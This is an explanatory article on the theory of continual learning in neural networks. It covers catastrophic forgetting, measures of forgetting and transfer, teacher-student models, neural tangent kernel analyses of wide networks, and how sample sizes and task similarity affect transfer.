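# Theories of continual learning: the neural tangent kernel, PAC learning and computational complexity

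## What is continual learning, and what must a theory of it explain?

Continual learning is the training of a single model on a sequence of tasks, with the aim that it ends up good at all of them. A task is a distribution over inputs and labels, together with the samples the learner draws from it. The learner has free access to the current task's data but has mostly lost the data from earlier tasks, because storing it costs too much or privacy rules forbid it. As training adjusts a neural network's parameters to a new task, its performance on earlier tasks usually drops, often quickly and by a large amount. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

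*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small parameter changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, showed that they do not, even after only a little training on the new data. The forgetting comes from the order in which the examples arrive, not from a lack of room in the network, since the same network can learn both tasks if their examples are mixed together. In industry, the usual remedy is to retrain from scratch on all the data, which is expensive.

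Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, give a definition of the setting wide enough to cover very different methods. After task $t$ the learner holds the model's parameters $\theta_t$ and some extra information $I_t$, and it computes both from what it held before and from the current data $\hat P_t$:

$$\theta_t = A_\theta(\theta_{t-1}, I_{t-1}, \hat P_t), \qquad I_t = A_I(\theta_t, I_{t-1}, \hat P_t).$$

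Any information the learner retains about earlier tasks must be stored in $\theta$ or in the extra information $I$. This extra information can be a set of old examples, a list of which parameters matter, a full copy of every earlier model, or nothing.

### Whether the model knows which task it faces

Two experiments with the same data in the same order can differ greatly in difficulty, depending on what information the model receives at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three cases. In task-incremental learning, the model receives the task's identity along with the input and chooses only among that task's labels. In domain-incremental learning, the model does not receive the task's identity, but it doesn't need it because every task has the same possible labels. In class-incremental learning, each task adds new classes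 and the model must choose among all the classes from every task so far, so it has to infer the task as well as the label.

Their experiments on Split MNIST, a standard toy problem that divides a collection of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each, illustrate the gap. Ordinary sequential training ended with an average accuracy of 84% in the task-incremental case, 60% in the domain-incremental case and 20% in the class-incremental case. A network would score 20% if it classified only the most recent pair of digits correctly. Training on all the data at once gave at least 98% in every case.

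In task-incremental learning, the model is told which task it is doing, so forgetting is easy to avoid by training a separate small network for each task and leaving the old ones unchanged. This method scored 99.6% on Split MNIST, and most of the more sophisticated methods scored lower. The hard part is getting the tasks to help each other. The effect of one task on another is called transfer, and it can help or hurt. Transfer is forward when earlier tasks affect a later one and backward when later tasks affect an earlier one.

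### The main families of methods

Regularisation methods add a penalty for moving parameters that mattered to earlier tasks. A common form is $\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^\top \Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^*)$, where $\theta^*$ is the parameter vector at the end of the previous task and $\Sigma$ holds estimates of importance. Replay methods store some past examples, or generate substitutes, and train on them alongside the new data. Gradient projection removes the part of each update that would interfere with old tasks, without changing the loss. The last family adds parameters for each task, from a new output layer to a whole new network, and often freezes the old ones.

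These methods differ considerably in how well they work when task identity is not given. Elastic weight consolidation, a regularisation method, reached 99% on task-incremental Split MNIST but 21% on the class-incremental version, barely better than using no continual learning method. Replay with 100 stored examples per digit reached 99% on the task-incremental version and 89% on the class-incremental one. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that a regularisation penalty can preserve the boundary between 0 and 1 while the network learns the boundary between 2 and 3, but only replay lets the network compare a 1 with a 2.

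### What counts as forgetting

Theorists do not agree on what to measure, and this causes several of their apparent disagreements. Much of the theory concerns generalisation error, the expected error on new data from a task's distribution. Some results concern only the error on the training samples, and some measures do not involve error at all.

Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, look at how far the model's outputs on an old task's test inputs have moved:

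$$\Delta = \sum_{x} \big(f_{\text{later}}(x) - f_{\text{earlier}}(x)\big)^2 .$$

Because this formula doesn't use labels, a change that corrects an old mistake adds to $\Delta$ just as a change that introduces one does. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) instead defines forgetting as the rise in generalisation error on the first task since the switch to the second, which is negative if later training helps.

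For linear regression, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, wait until the last of $k$ rounds of training and then average the squared loss over the tasks of all $k$ rounds:

$$F(k) = \frac1k \sum_{t=1}^{k} \lVert X_t w_k - y_t \rVert^2 ,$$

where $X_t$ and $y_t$ are the training inputs and labels of round $t$ and $w_k$ is the final weight vector. This is a level of loss and not a rise, but in their setting the model fits each task perfectly at the moment of training, so every bit of loss at the end is loss that appeared since. For the same reason the squared change in outputs, if one computed it on the training inputs, would equal the loss. The first three measures can therefore come very close to one another under strong assumptions, and drift apart without them.

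The remaining two are pass-or-fail. Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, require that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the final model has error at most $\epsilon$ on every task in the sequence. Knoblauch and colleagues allow any yes-or-no criterion for a model on a task, such as loss at most $\epsilon$, and call a learner optimal if, after each new task, its model still passes on all the tasks so far. A guarantee for every task is much stronger than a guarantee on average, since a model that is perfect on 99 tasks and always wrong on the hundredth has an average error of 1%. The average alone guarantees error at most $\epsilon$ on each of $k$ tasks only if it is at most $\epsilon/k$.

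The table below gives invented accuracies, in per cent, for three models that learn task A and then task B.

| Model | A, before B | A, after B | B, after B | Average at the end | Drop on A | At least 80 on both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 78 | 98 | 88 | 20 | no |
| 2 | 84 | 83 | 85 | 84 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | 60 | 65 | 75 | 70 | −5 | no |

Model 1 has the best average, model 3 has the least forgetting (it improved on A), and only model 2 passes the threshold. Model 3 also shows why counting changed outputs is an odd way to measure forgetting. Its accuracy on A could not have risen unless some of its outputs on A had changed, so $\Delta$ would indicate forgetting even though the drop in accuracy is negative, meaning a gain.

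Papers also define transfer differently. Karakida and Akaho (2021), in *Learning Curves for Continual Learning in Neural Networks*, compare the network's error on the second task with the error of a model trained on that task alone. Lee and colleagues use a simpler measure, which is how much the error on the second task has fallen since training switched to it. By their definition, a network can show positive transfer even if a fresh network would have learned the second task better.

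### Teacher-student models

Much of the early theory of forgetting comes from teacher-student models, in which a teacher network of known form produces the labels that a student network learns from. These models let theorists set exactly how similar two tasks are by choosing the similarity of their teachers. Nobody can say exactly how similar two tasks are when they use real photographs.

Lee and colleagues' version has two teachers, one per task. The inputs are random vectors with independent Gaussian entries. In the simplest case each teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two, so the student can represent both tasks. The student shares its first layer of weights across tasks but has separate output weights for each, which makes this a task-incremental problem. The similarity $V$ is the cosine of the angle between the teachers' input weights, so it is 0 for unrelated features and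 1 for identical ones. The student trains by stochastic gradient descent, with a fresh sample at every step.

The model can be solved because the error depends on the inputs only through a few overlaps, the inner products among the weight vectors of the student and teachers. As the input dimension grows, the randomness in these overlaps averages out and they follow a closed set of ordinary differential equations. Solving the equations gives the error on both tasks throughout training, and simulations with 10,000 input dimensions match the solution closely.

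The best-known result is that forgetting is worst when the tasks are moderately similar. With unrelated teachers, the student's error on the first task stays low for a while and then rises somewhat. When the teachers have identical input weights, the error jumps right after the switch but settles at a fairly low level. In between, the student forgets much more. *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) attributes this to a trade-off between re-using hidden units and activating new ones. *Optimal Protocols for Continual Learning via Statistical Physics and Control Theory* (Mori, Sarao Mannelli and Mignacco, 2025) explains the trade-off for a student with two hidden units. If the tasks are very different, one unit learns the new task and the other keeps the old one. If they are very similar, the old features remain useful. At intermediate similarity, both units shift towards the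 new task, so neither retains the old one.

The model was built to explain an experiment in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020). Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu trained image classifiers on two classes of photographs, then on a second task made by blending the original images and labels with those of a dissimilar task. They varied the similarity between the two tasks by changing the proportions of the blend, and forgetting peaked at intermediate similarity. The finding therefore does not depend on Gaussian inputs or tiny networks.

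It does depend on what "similar" means. Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, study wide networks with one output layer for all tasks, and in a simplified version of their theory the error on the first task's training data after learning the second is

$$F_{2,1} = 2(\gamma_{\text{RF}} - \gamma_{\text{rule}}).$$

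Here $\gamma_{\text{RF}}$ measures how much the two tasks rely on the same features, and $\gamma_{\text{rule}}$ measures how similarly they use those features. Forgetting is small if both are high or both are low. It is large when the tasks share features but use them in opposite ways. *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning* finds a similar result in a linear teacher-student model, where similar input features with dissimilar output weights are the worst combination for both retention and transfer. A single similarity score does not separate these two kinds of similarity, which is probably why the peak in forgetting at intermediate similarity was puzzling at first.

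The effect of task similarity also depends on the training schedule, so the finding that intermediate similarity is worst is best read as applying to plain sequential training. In linear regression, Evron and colleagues found that forgetting peaks at intermediate angles between two tasks after a single pass, but that nearly aligned tasks become the worst if training keeps alternating between them. Mori and colleagues used control theory to compute the best times to replay the first task. Their schedule starts with the new task alone and brings the old one back later. It gave the lowest average error on the two tasks at intermediate similarity, the reverse of the usual result.

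### What is left to explain

Teacher-student models give exact learning curves, but only under strong assumptions. The inputs are typically Gaussian and the labels come from a small network, and real data may not resemble either. (The theory of Shan and colleagues drops the assumptions about data but requires very wide networks.) The results describe the typical case, so they don't bound how badly a learner could do on an unlucky or adversarial sequence of tasks. We also learn little from them about memory, because Lee and colleagues supply unlimited fresh samples and Mori and colleagues don't limit how many old samples the learner may revisit. Since the equations describe only gradient descent, a bad outcome doesn't show whether another algorithm would have done better, or whether every algorithm that could do better would take impossibly long to run.

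Three bodies of theory address these gaps. The first uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the inner product of a network's parameter gradients at two inputs, which stays fixed during training if the network is wide enough and suitably scaled. Researchers use it to study how much training on a new task changes the outputs on an old one, whatever data the two tasks contain. The second, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, is a framework for measuring the resources a learner needs to reach a chosen error with high probability. For continual learning, these resources are the examples and bits of memory needed to do well on every task, even on the hardest sequence that the assumptions allow. The third, computational complexity, concerns running time, specifically whether any efficient algorithm can find, after each new task, a model that still performs well enough on all the earlier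 ones.

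## How does a very wide network forget?

Training an ordinary network changes both the features its hidden layers compute and how its output layer combines them, which makes forgetting hard to calculate. In a sufficiently wide network, the features hardly change. Training then amounts to linear regression on fixed features, and an exact formula gives how much training on a later task changes the network's outputs on an earlier one.

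### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose gradient descent trains a network with parameters $\theta$ and a single output $f(x)$ on the squared loss $\tfrac12\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)^2$. If the steps are very small, the parameters move at the rate

$$\dot\theta = -\eta \sum_i \big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\,\nabla f(x_i),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, the dot means rate of change during training, and $\nabla f(x)$ is the gradient of the output at $x$ with respect to the parameters. By the chain rule, the output at any input $x$ changes at the rate $\nabla f(x)\cdot\dot\theta$, so

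$$\dot f(x) = -\eta \sum_i \Theta(x,x_i)\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big), \qquad \Theta(x,x') = \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x').$$

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named $\Theta$ the neural tangent kernel. The kernel measures how far a training step on one input moves the output at another. The error on $x_i$ has no effect on the output at $x$ if $\Theta(x,x_i)$ is zero, but moves it a lot if $\Theta(x,x_i)$ is large, even when $x$ belongs to a task that ended long ago.

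These equations hold for any differentiable network, but they are hard to use because the kernel is a sum over every parameter, changes as the parameters change, and depends on the random starting point (*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Jacot and colleagues proved that all three problems disappear as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. The kernel then starts at the same value for every random initialization and keeps that value throughout training. It depends only on the network's depth, its activation function and the variance of its initial parameters, and a layer-by-layer formula gives it without summing over parameters.

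### Why the kernel stays fixed

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, explain this with a network that has one hidden layer of $m$ units and takes a single number as input:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m v_i\,\sigma(w_i x).$$

The output weights $v_i$ are fixed at $+1$ or $-1$, and training adjusts only the weights $w_i$, which start as standard Gaussian draws. The function $\sigma$ is smooth, for example tanh. The theory requires the factor $1/\sqrt m$, which keeps the initial output at about the same size whatever the width.

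The $i$-th entry of the gradient is $v_i\sigma'(w_ix)x/\sqrt m$. The squared length of the gradient is therefore an average of $\sigma'(w_ix)^2x^2$ over the units, so it stays about the same size as $m$ increases. The matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) determines how fast the gradient changes. It is diagonal because no term of $f$ involves two different weights, and its diagonal entries are $v_i\sigma''(w_ix)x^2/\sqrt m$. If the weights move a distance $R$, the gradient changes by at most a constant times $R/\sqrt m$. For large $m$ this change is negligible compared with the gradient's length, so $f$ is nearly linear in the weights over that distance.

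$R$ does not grow with the width, which the argument requires. Each weight moves by about $1/\sqrt m$, so the total distance moved by all $m$ weights stays about the same as the network gets wider. Liu and colleagues point out that this distance cannot shrink to zero either, because the weights must move far enough to correct the initial error. They therefore attribute the linear behavior of wide networks to the function having almost no curvature over that distance, and reject the common explanation that the weights barely move.

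The resulting model is linear in its parameters, though usually not in its inputs:

$$f(x) \approx f_0(x) + \phi(x)(\theta-\theta_0), \qquad \phi(x) = \nabla f_0(x).$$

Here $f_0$ is the network before training, and the row vector $\phi(x)$ holds the fixed features of $x$. The kernel is the inner product of two such vectors, $\Theta(x,x')=\phi(x)\phi(x')^\top$. Researchers call this the kernel regime or the lazy regime.

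Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that the gap between the network's outputs and the linear model's stays of order one over the square root of the width throughout training. The proof applies to fully connected networks trained with squared loss and a small enough learning rate. In their experiments, the linear model also tracked a convolutional network with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The gap grew with the amount of training data and shrank with width.

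A very wide network is not always close to linear in its parameters. Liu and colleagues show that if the network applies a non-linear function to its output, or has one narrow layer in the middle, the second derivatives generally stay large and the kernel changes during training, however wide the other layers are.

### Each task fits what the earlier ones left over

Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, applied the linear model to a sequence of tasks. The features come from the untrained network, so they are the same for every task. Let $X_n$ and $y_n$ be the training inputs and labels of task $n$, and let $\phi(X_n)$ be the matrix with one row of features per input. While the network trains on task $n$, its outputs on that task are

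$$f(X_n) = f_{n-1}(X_n) + \phi(X_n)(\theta-\theta_{n-1}).$$

To fit the labels, the second term must equal the residual $r_n = y_n - f_{n-1}(X_n)$, which is the part of the labels that the model does not already predict. Every gradient step adds multiples of the rows of $\phi(X_n)$ to the parameters. The total change must therefore have the form $\theta_n-\theta_{n-1}=\phi(X_n)^\top a$, with one coefficient in $a$ for each example. Substituting this into the requirement gives $\Theta(X_n,X_n)\,a = r_n$, where $\Theta(X_n,X_n)=\phi(X_n)\phi(X_n)^\top$ is the matrix of kernel values between the task's inputs. If this matrix is invertible,

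$$\theta_n-\theta_{n-1} = \phi(X_n)^\top\,\Theta(X_n,X_n)^{-1} r_n .$$

Multiplying by $\phi(x)$ gives the model's new output at any input:

$$f_n(x) = f_{n-1}(x) + \Theta(x,X_n)\,\Theta(X_n,X_n)^{-1} r_n .$$

The second term is a kernel regression on the residuals. It is a weighted sum of the kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs, with weights chosen so that the sum equals the residual at each training input. If the model already predicts task $n$ perfectly, the residuals are zero and the model doesn't change. Otherwise, gradient descent makes the smallest parameter change that fits the new task.

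Bennani and colleagues also allow a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_{n-1}\rVert^2$ on the distance from the previous task's parameters, which replaces the inverse with $(\Theta(X_n,X_n)+\lambda I)^{-1}$. The penalty mostly makes each update smaller, so the network forgets less of the old task but also learns less of the new one. Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2025), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, similarly show that for two-layer networks in the kernel regime, regularised training is equivalent to ordinary training with a different step size, and so does not mitigate forgetting.

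### Two tasks with one example each

The smallest interesting case has two features and one example per task. Task A has feature vector $(1,0)$ and label 1. Task B has feature vector $(\cos t,\sin t)$ and label $y_B$, so $t$ is the angle between the tasks. The weights and outputs start at zero. Both vectors have length 1, so each example has a kernel value of 1 with itself and $\cos t$ with the other.

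Training on A gives the weights $(1,0)$. The output on B is then $\cos t$, which leaves a residual of $y_B-\cos t$, and training on B adds $(y_B-\cos t)(\cos t,\sin t)$ to the weights. The output on A is simply the first weight, so it drifts by

$$(y_B-\cos t)\cos t .$$

If $y_B=-1$ and $t=60°$, the residual is $-1.5$ and the cosine is $0.5$, so the output on A falls by 0.75, from 1 to 0.25. With $y_B=+1$, the drift is $(1-\cos t)\cos t$, which is 0.25 at 60° and raises the output on A to 1.25.

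| Angle between tasks | Output on A after B, if B's label is −1 | Output on A after B, if B's label is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30° | −0.62 | 1.12 |
| 45° | −0.21 | 1.21 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 75° | 0.67 | 1.19 |
| 90° | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the labels conflict, forgetting gets steadily worse as the tasks align. At 0° the two tasks give the same input opposite labels, and the network keeps the more recent one. If the labels agree, the drift is largest at 60°. It is zero at 90° because the update for B doesn't affect A, and zero at 0° because the network has nothing left to learn from B.

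In teacher-student models, hidden units switch from the old task to the new one. The features in this example never change, so forgetting can peak at intermediate similarity without such switching.

If the network classifies by the sign of its output and $y_B=-1$, it misclassifies A only at angles below about 52°. At larger angles, its accuracy on A does not drop, although its output on A has changed.

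All of this forgetting comes from the training procedure, not from a lack of capacity. At 60° with $y_B=-1$, the weights $(1,-\sqrt3)$ give exactly 1 on A and $-1$ on B. They lie on the line of weight vectors that fit B, about 1.73 from the starting point $(1,0)$. But gradient descent goes to the nearest point on that line, which is $(0.25,-1.30)$, at a distance of 1.5. Evron and colleagues describe sequential linear regression in general as a series of such projections onto the solution sets of successive tasks.

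A formula in Karakida and Akaho gives another view of the same problem. When the initial outputs are zero, the final model is a weighted sum of kernel values, with coefficients $a_A$ for task A's examples and $a_B$ for task B's. Training on both tasks together would solve

$$\begin{pmatrix}\Theta(A,A) & \Theta(A,B)\\ \Theta(B,A) & \Theta(B,B)\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}a_A\\ a_B\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}y_A\\ y_B\end{pmatrix}.$$

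Training on A and then B solves the same system with $\Theta(A,B)$ set to zero. For a longer sequence of tasks, every block above the diagonal is set to zero. In the example at 60° with $y_B=-1$, joint training gives coefficients of 2 and $-2$, and sequential training gives 1 and $-1.5$. Joint training raises A's coefficient to 2 to offset what B's examples subtract from the prediction on A, while sequential training leaves it at 1 because it was fixed before training on B began.

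### The overlap between tasks

With many examples per task, each task covers a whole subspace of features, and the single angle $t$ becomes a set of angles. Let $a$ be an old task and $b$ the most recent one. Because the model is linear, the outputs on the old inputs have drifted by $\phi(X_a)(\theta_b-\theta_a)$, and the measure of forgetting in Doan and colleagues, $\Delta$, is the squared length of this vector. Adding up the parameter changes from all the tasks after $a$ gives

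$$\Delta = \Big\lVert \sum_{k=a+1}^{b} \phi(X_a)\,\phi(X_k)^\top\big[\phi(X_k)\phi(X_k)^\top+\lambda I\big]^{-1} r_k \Big\rVert^2 .$$

Doan and colleagues then factor each task's feature matrix by singular value decomposition, $\phi(X_k)=U_k\Sigma_kV_k^\top$. The columns of $V_k$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the features of the task's inputs. The diagonal matrix $\Sigma_k$ holds the singular values, which measure how far the inputs extend along each direction, and $U_k$ relates the directions to the individual inputs. The bracketed inverse becomes $U_k(\Sigma_k^2+\lambda I)^{-1}U_k^\top$, and since $U_k^\top U_k=I$, the formula simplifies to

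$$\Delta = \Big\lVert \sum_{k=a+1}^{b} U_a\,\Sigma_a\,O_k\,M_k\,r_k \Big\rVert^2, \qquad O_k = V_a^\top V_k, \qquad M_k=\Sigma_k(\Sigma_k^2+\lambda I)^{-1}U_k^\top .$$

The matrix $O_k$ is the NTK overlap matrix. The formula is easiest to follow from right to left:

- The residual $r_k$ is what the model still has to learn from task $k$.
- $M_k$ converts the residual into a movement of the parameters along each of task $k$'s directions. Without a penalty it divides by the singular values, so the network must move a long way to fit a residual along a direction in which the inputs barely extend.
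- $O_k$ keeps only the part of this movement that lies in the old task's directions. Orthogonal gradient descent and related methods reduce forgetting by shrinking this overlap.
- $\Sigma_a$ scales the result by how far the old inputs extend along each direction.
- $U_a$ translates the result back into outputs on individual inputs, without changing its total length.

The sum is inside the norm, so drifts from different tasks can cancel. In the two-vector example at 60°, task B with label $-1$ lowered the output on A from 1 to 0.25. Suppose a third task has the same input as B but the label 0.5, which is the output the model gave on that input before it trained on B. Its update exactly reverses the previous one. The output on A returns to 1 and $\Delta$ returns to zero, although the network has seen no more data from A. (It has now forgotten B.)

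The singular values of $O_k$ are the cosines of the principal angles between the two tasks' feature spaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen. For example, two walls that meet at a right angle have principal angles of 0°, because both contain the vertical line where they meet, and 90°, because their horizontal directions are perpendicular.

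If there is only one later task, $b$, this gives the bound

$$\Delta \le \sigma_a^2\,\cos^2\!\alpha_b\,\lVert M_b r_b\rVert^2,$$

where $\sigma_a$ is the largest singular value of the old task and $\alpha_b$ is the first principal angle. In the two-vector example at 60° with $y_B=-1$, the right-hand side is $1\times0.25\times2.25=0.5625$, which is exactly the squared drift, $0.75^2$.

For several later tasks, Doan and colleagues simply add up these terms, but the bound as they state it is too small. Two tasks that each raise an old output by 1 raise it by 2 in total, and the square of 2 is 4, whereas the separate squares add up to only 2. The correct bound for $K$ later tasks has an extra factor of $K$:

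$$\Delta \le K\,\sigma_a^2\sum_{k=a+1}^{b}\cos^2\!\alpha_k\,\lVert M_k r_k\rVert^2 .$$

This bound can also be far too large, because it uses only the first principal angle. If two tasks share a single direction, its cosine is 1 even if they have nothing else in common. Most pairs of image tasks probably share such a direction, for example overall brightness.

Doan and colleagues say their result shows that forgetting increases as tasks align. Their bound does increase with alignment if the residuals stay the same size. But the residuals usually depend on alignment too, and if the labels agree, they shrink as the tasks become more similar. This is why, with label $+1$, task A's output drifts less at 30° than at 60°.

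### What the formula assumes

The derivation assumes infinite width, a kernel that stays fixed across tasks, squared loss, and training to convergence on each task. The fixed kernel is the most restrictive assumption, because it prevents the network from learning new features. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* objects that a fixed kernel "cannot be the crux of deep learning". Experiments are needed to determine how closely real networks follow the theory.

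Squared loss matters because it gives the regression a finite solution. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, some outputs keep growing throughout training. Lee, Xiao and colleagues found that the linear approximation can then become much worse late in training. Training to convergence also matters, because a network that stops early has fitted only part of the residual, so its outputs on old tasks have usually changed less.

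Taheri and colleagues drop the assumptions of infinite width and full convergence for one particular problem. In each of their $K$ tasks, the inputs form four noisy clusters in $d$ dimensions, placed so that no linear boundary separates the two labels. The clusters of different tasks lie in perpendicular directions. A network with one hidden layer of $m$ units takes $T$ gradient steps on $n$ samples per task, with a hinge loss in place of squared loss. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the rise in an old task's training loss is at most

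$$\frac{\eta T\sqrt K}{d\sqrt n}+\frac{\eta T\sqrt K}{d^2}+\frac{\eta^2T^2K^2}{\sqrt m}.$$

More training steps increase forgetting, and more samples or hidden units reduce it. More samples help even though the tasks are perpendicular, probably because noise makes individual inputs from different tasks overlap slightly and a larger sample averages the noise out. Taheri and colleagues prove that forgetting vanishes if the width $m$ grows like $d^8K^4$, which for 10 dimensions and 5 tasks would be about 60 billion hidden units, ignoring constants. A narrower network may be enough. In their experiments, the effects of sample size, width and early stopping also appeared with other losses, datasets and architectures.

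### Separate output heads do not interact

Many continual learning experiments use a network with several outputs, or heads, on top of shared hidden layers. Karakida and Akaho point out that in the infinitely wide limit, training one head on a task does not disturb the others, even though it changes the hidden weights they all depend on.

The one-hidden-layer network shows why. Give head $c$ its own random output weights $v_i^{(c)}$, each $+1$ or $-1$. The kernel between head $c$ at input $x$ and head $c'$ at input $x'$ is

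$$\frac{xx'}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m v_i^{(c)}v_i^{(c')}\,\sigma'(w_ix)\,\sigma'(w_ix').$$

If $c$ and $c'$ are the same head, the product $v_i^{(c)}v_i^{(c')}$ is always 1 and the average settles at a fixed value. If they are different heads, the product is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and the average tends to zero as the width grows. Training one head still moves the hidden weights, but the effects of these movements on any other head cancel out. Jacot and colleagues had proved more generally that the limiting kernel of a deep network is a single function multiplied by the identity matrix over the outputs, which means that each head learns as if it were a separate network.

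For task-incremental learning with one head per task, the kernel theory therefore predicts no forgetting and no transfer. In the teacher-student model of Lee, Goldt and Saxe, each task also had its own output weights, but the student still forgot because it was small and its features changed. The kernel theory does not account for this kind of forgetting.

A network with separate heads can still make errors in class-incremental learning. Kernel studies usually treat classification as regression, with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the old heads receive a target of 0 on every new image, they learn from the new task and can forget. Even if training leaves an old head unchanged, a new head that was never trained on the old images may give a higher output on them.

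Because the heads are independent, Karakida and Akaho could analyse a single head without loss of generality. In their theory, transfer and forgetting occur only when successive tasks train the same output, whether on different target functions or on new samples of the same function.

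## When does earlier learning help, and do sample sizes and task order matter?

In a very wide network, one task can help or harm another only if both train the same output. Whether it helps depends on how similar the tasks are and how many examples each has. Karakida and Akaho worked out this dependence for the kernel regime by averaging the network's error over possible training sets.

### Two tasks with similar targets

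Tasks A and B draw their inputs from the same distribution, and the target functions $f_A$ and $f_B$ produce their labels without noise. Karakida and Akaho write each target as a weighted sum of the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are basic patterns that each have an eigenvalue $\eta_i$. The network needs fewer examples to learn a pattern with a larger eigenvalue. The coefficients of the two targets are random with correlation $\rho$, which is 1 for identical targets and 0 for unrelated ones.

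The analysis averages over training samples using the replica method from statistical physics, which finds the average of a logarithm by averaging whole-number powers of the quantity inside it and then letting the power shrink to zero. That last step is not rigorous, but the resulting curves closely match simulations, including those of networks with 4,000 units per hidden layer and 100 samples per task.

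For a single task with $N$ samples, the method gives the generalisation error

$$E = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_i q_i^2\,\eta_i^2, \qquad q_i = \frac{\kappa}{\kappa+N\eta_i}.$$

Here $q_i$ is the share of pattern $i$ that is still missing from the network's average prediction. The constant $\kappa$ solves $\sum_i \eta_i/(\kappa+N\eta_i)=1$ and shrinks as $N$ grows. $\gamma=\sum_i N\eta_i^2/(\kappa+N\eta_i)^2$ lies between 0 and 1. It raises the error because the patterns cannot be fully distinguished on a limited set of inputs, so the network fits part of a pattern it has not learned with patterns it has.

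After training on A and then B, the error on B is

$$E_{A\to B} = \sum_i\Big[2(1-\rho)(1-q_{A,i})+\frac{q_{A,i}^2}{1-\gamma_A}\Big]E_{B,i},$$

where $E_{B,i}$ is what pattern $i$ would contribute to the error of a network trained on B alone. Training on A has helped with a pattern if the bracket is below 1 and harmed if it is above 1.

If task A has far more data than task B, the $q_{A,i}$ that matter are close to zero and the formula reduces to

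$$\frac{E_{A\to B}}{E_B}\approx 2(1-\rho).$$

The network already computes $f_A$ when it starts on B, so it has to learn the difference $f_B-f_A$. Both targets have variance 1 and their correlation is $\rho$, so the difference has variance $1+1-2\rho=2(1-\rho)$. The error on B is therefore $2(1-\rho)$ times what it would be without training on A. At $\rho=0.9$ it is a fifth as large. At $\rho=\tfrac12$ the earlier training does not change the error, and with unrelated targets ($\rho=0$) it doubles the error, because the network must unlearn $f_A$ as well as learn $f_B$.

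The threshold changes with less data on A, but Karakida and Akaho prove that training on A first always raises the error on B if $\rho<\sqrt{\gamma_A}/(1+\sqrt{\gamma_A})$, whatever the two sample sizes. For $\gamma_A=0.25$, this happens whenever the correlation between the targets is below one third.

The old task fares much worse. Its error after training on B is

$$E^{\text{back}}_{A\to B}=2(1-\rho)\sum_i \eta_i^2\,(1+F_i)\;+\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma_A}\sum_i E_{B,i}\,q_{A,i}^2 ,$$

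where $F_i$ is a correction that vanishes when both tasks have many samples. The second term vanishes too, which leaves $2(1-\rho)\sum_i\eta_i^2$, or $2(1-\rho)$ times the mean square of the target itself. No amount of data removes this error, since a network that has learned B well computes $f_B$ and is wrong on A wherever the targets differ. At $\rho=0.99$ it is only 2% of the target's mean square. But training on A alone would have driven the error towards zero, so with enough data the second task does harm at any similarity short of 1.

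Karakida and Akaho describe this as "literally" catastrophic, but much of the error is unavoidable. The two tasks have different targets for the same inputs and share one output, so no function can fit both. The best compromise is halfway between the targets. Its error on each task, relative to the target's mean square, is $\tfrac12(1-\rho)$. The sequentially trained network has a relative error of $2(1-\rho)$ on A and none on B, an average of $1-\rho$. About half of that average would remain even if the network trained on both tasks together.

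### The same target, learned twice

At $\rho=1$ there is no conflict between the tasks, and the second one simply brings new samples of the same function. The error becomes

$$E_{A\to B}=\frac{1}{(1-\gamma_A)(1-\gamma_B)}\sum_i q_{A,i}^2\,q_{B,i}^2\,\eta_i^2 ,$$

which is the same in either order. When the tasks have equal numbers of samples, the second always lowers the error. Karakida and Akaho prove that it ends up lower than the error of either task's model alone, and lower even than that of a model that averages the two.

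When sample sizes are very unequal, training on both tasks can give a higher error than training on only the larger one. If A has far more data than B, training on B after A multiplies the error by about $1/(1-\gamma_B)$, which is always above 1. For $\gamma_B=0.3$, the error rises by 43%, even though every label in B is correct. If B has far more data than A, the final error is about $1/(1-\gamma_A)$ times the error from training on B alone, so training on A first is worse than starting with no training.

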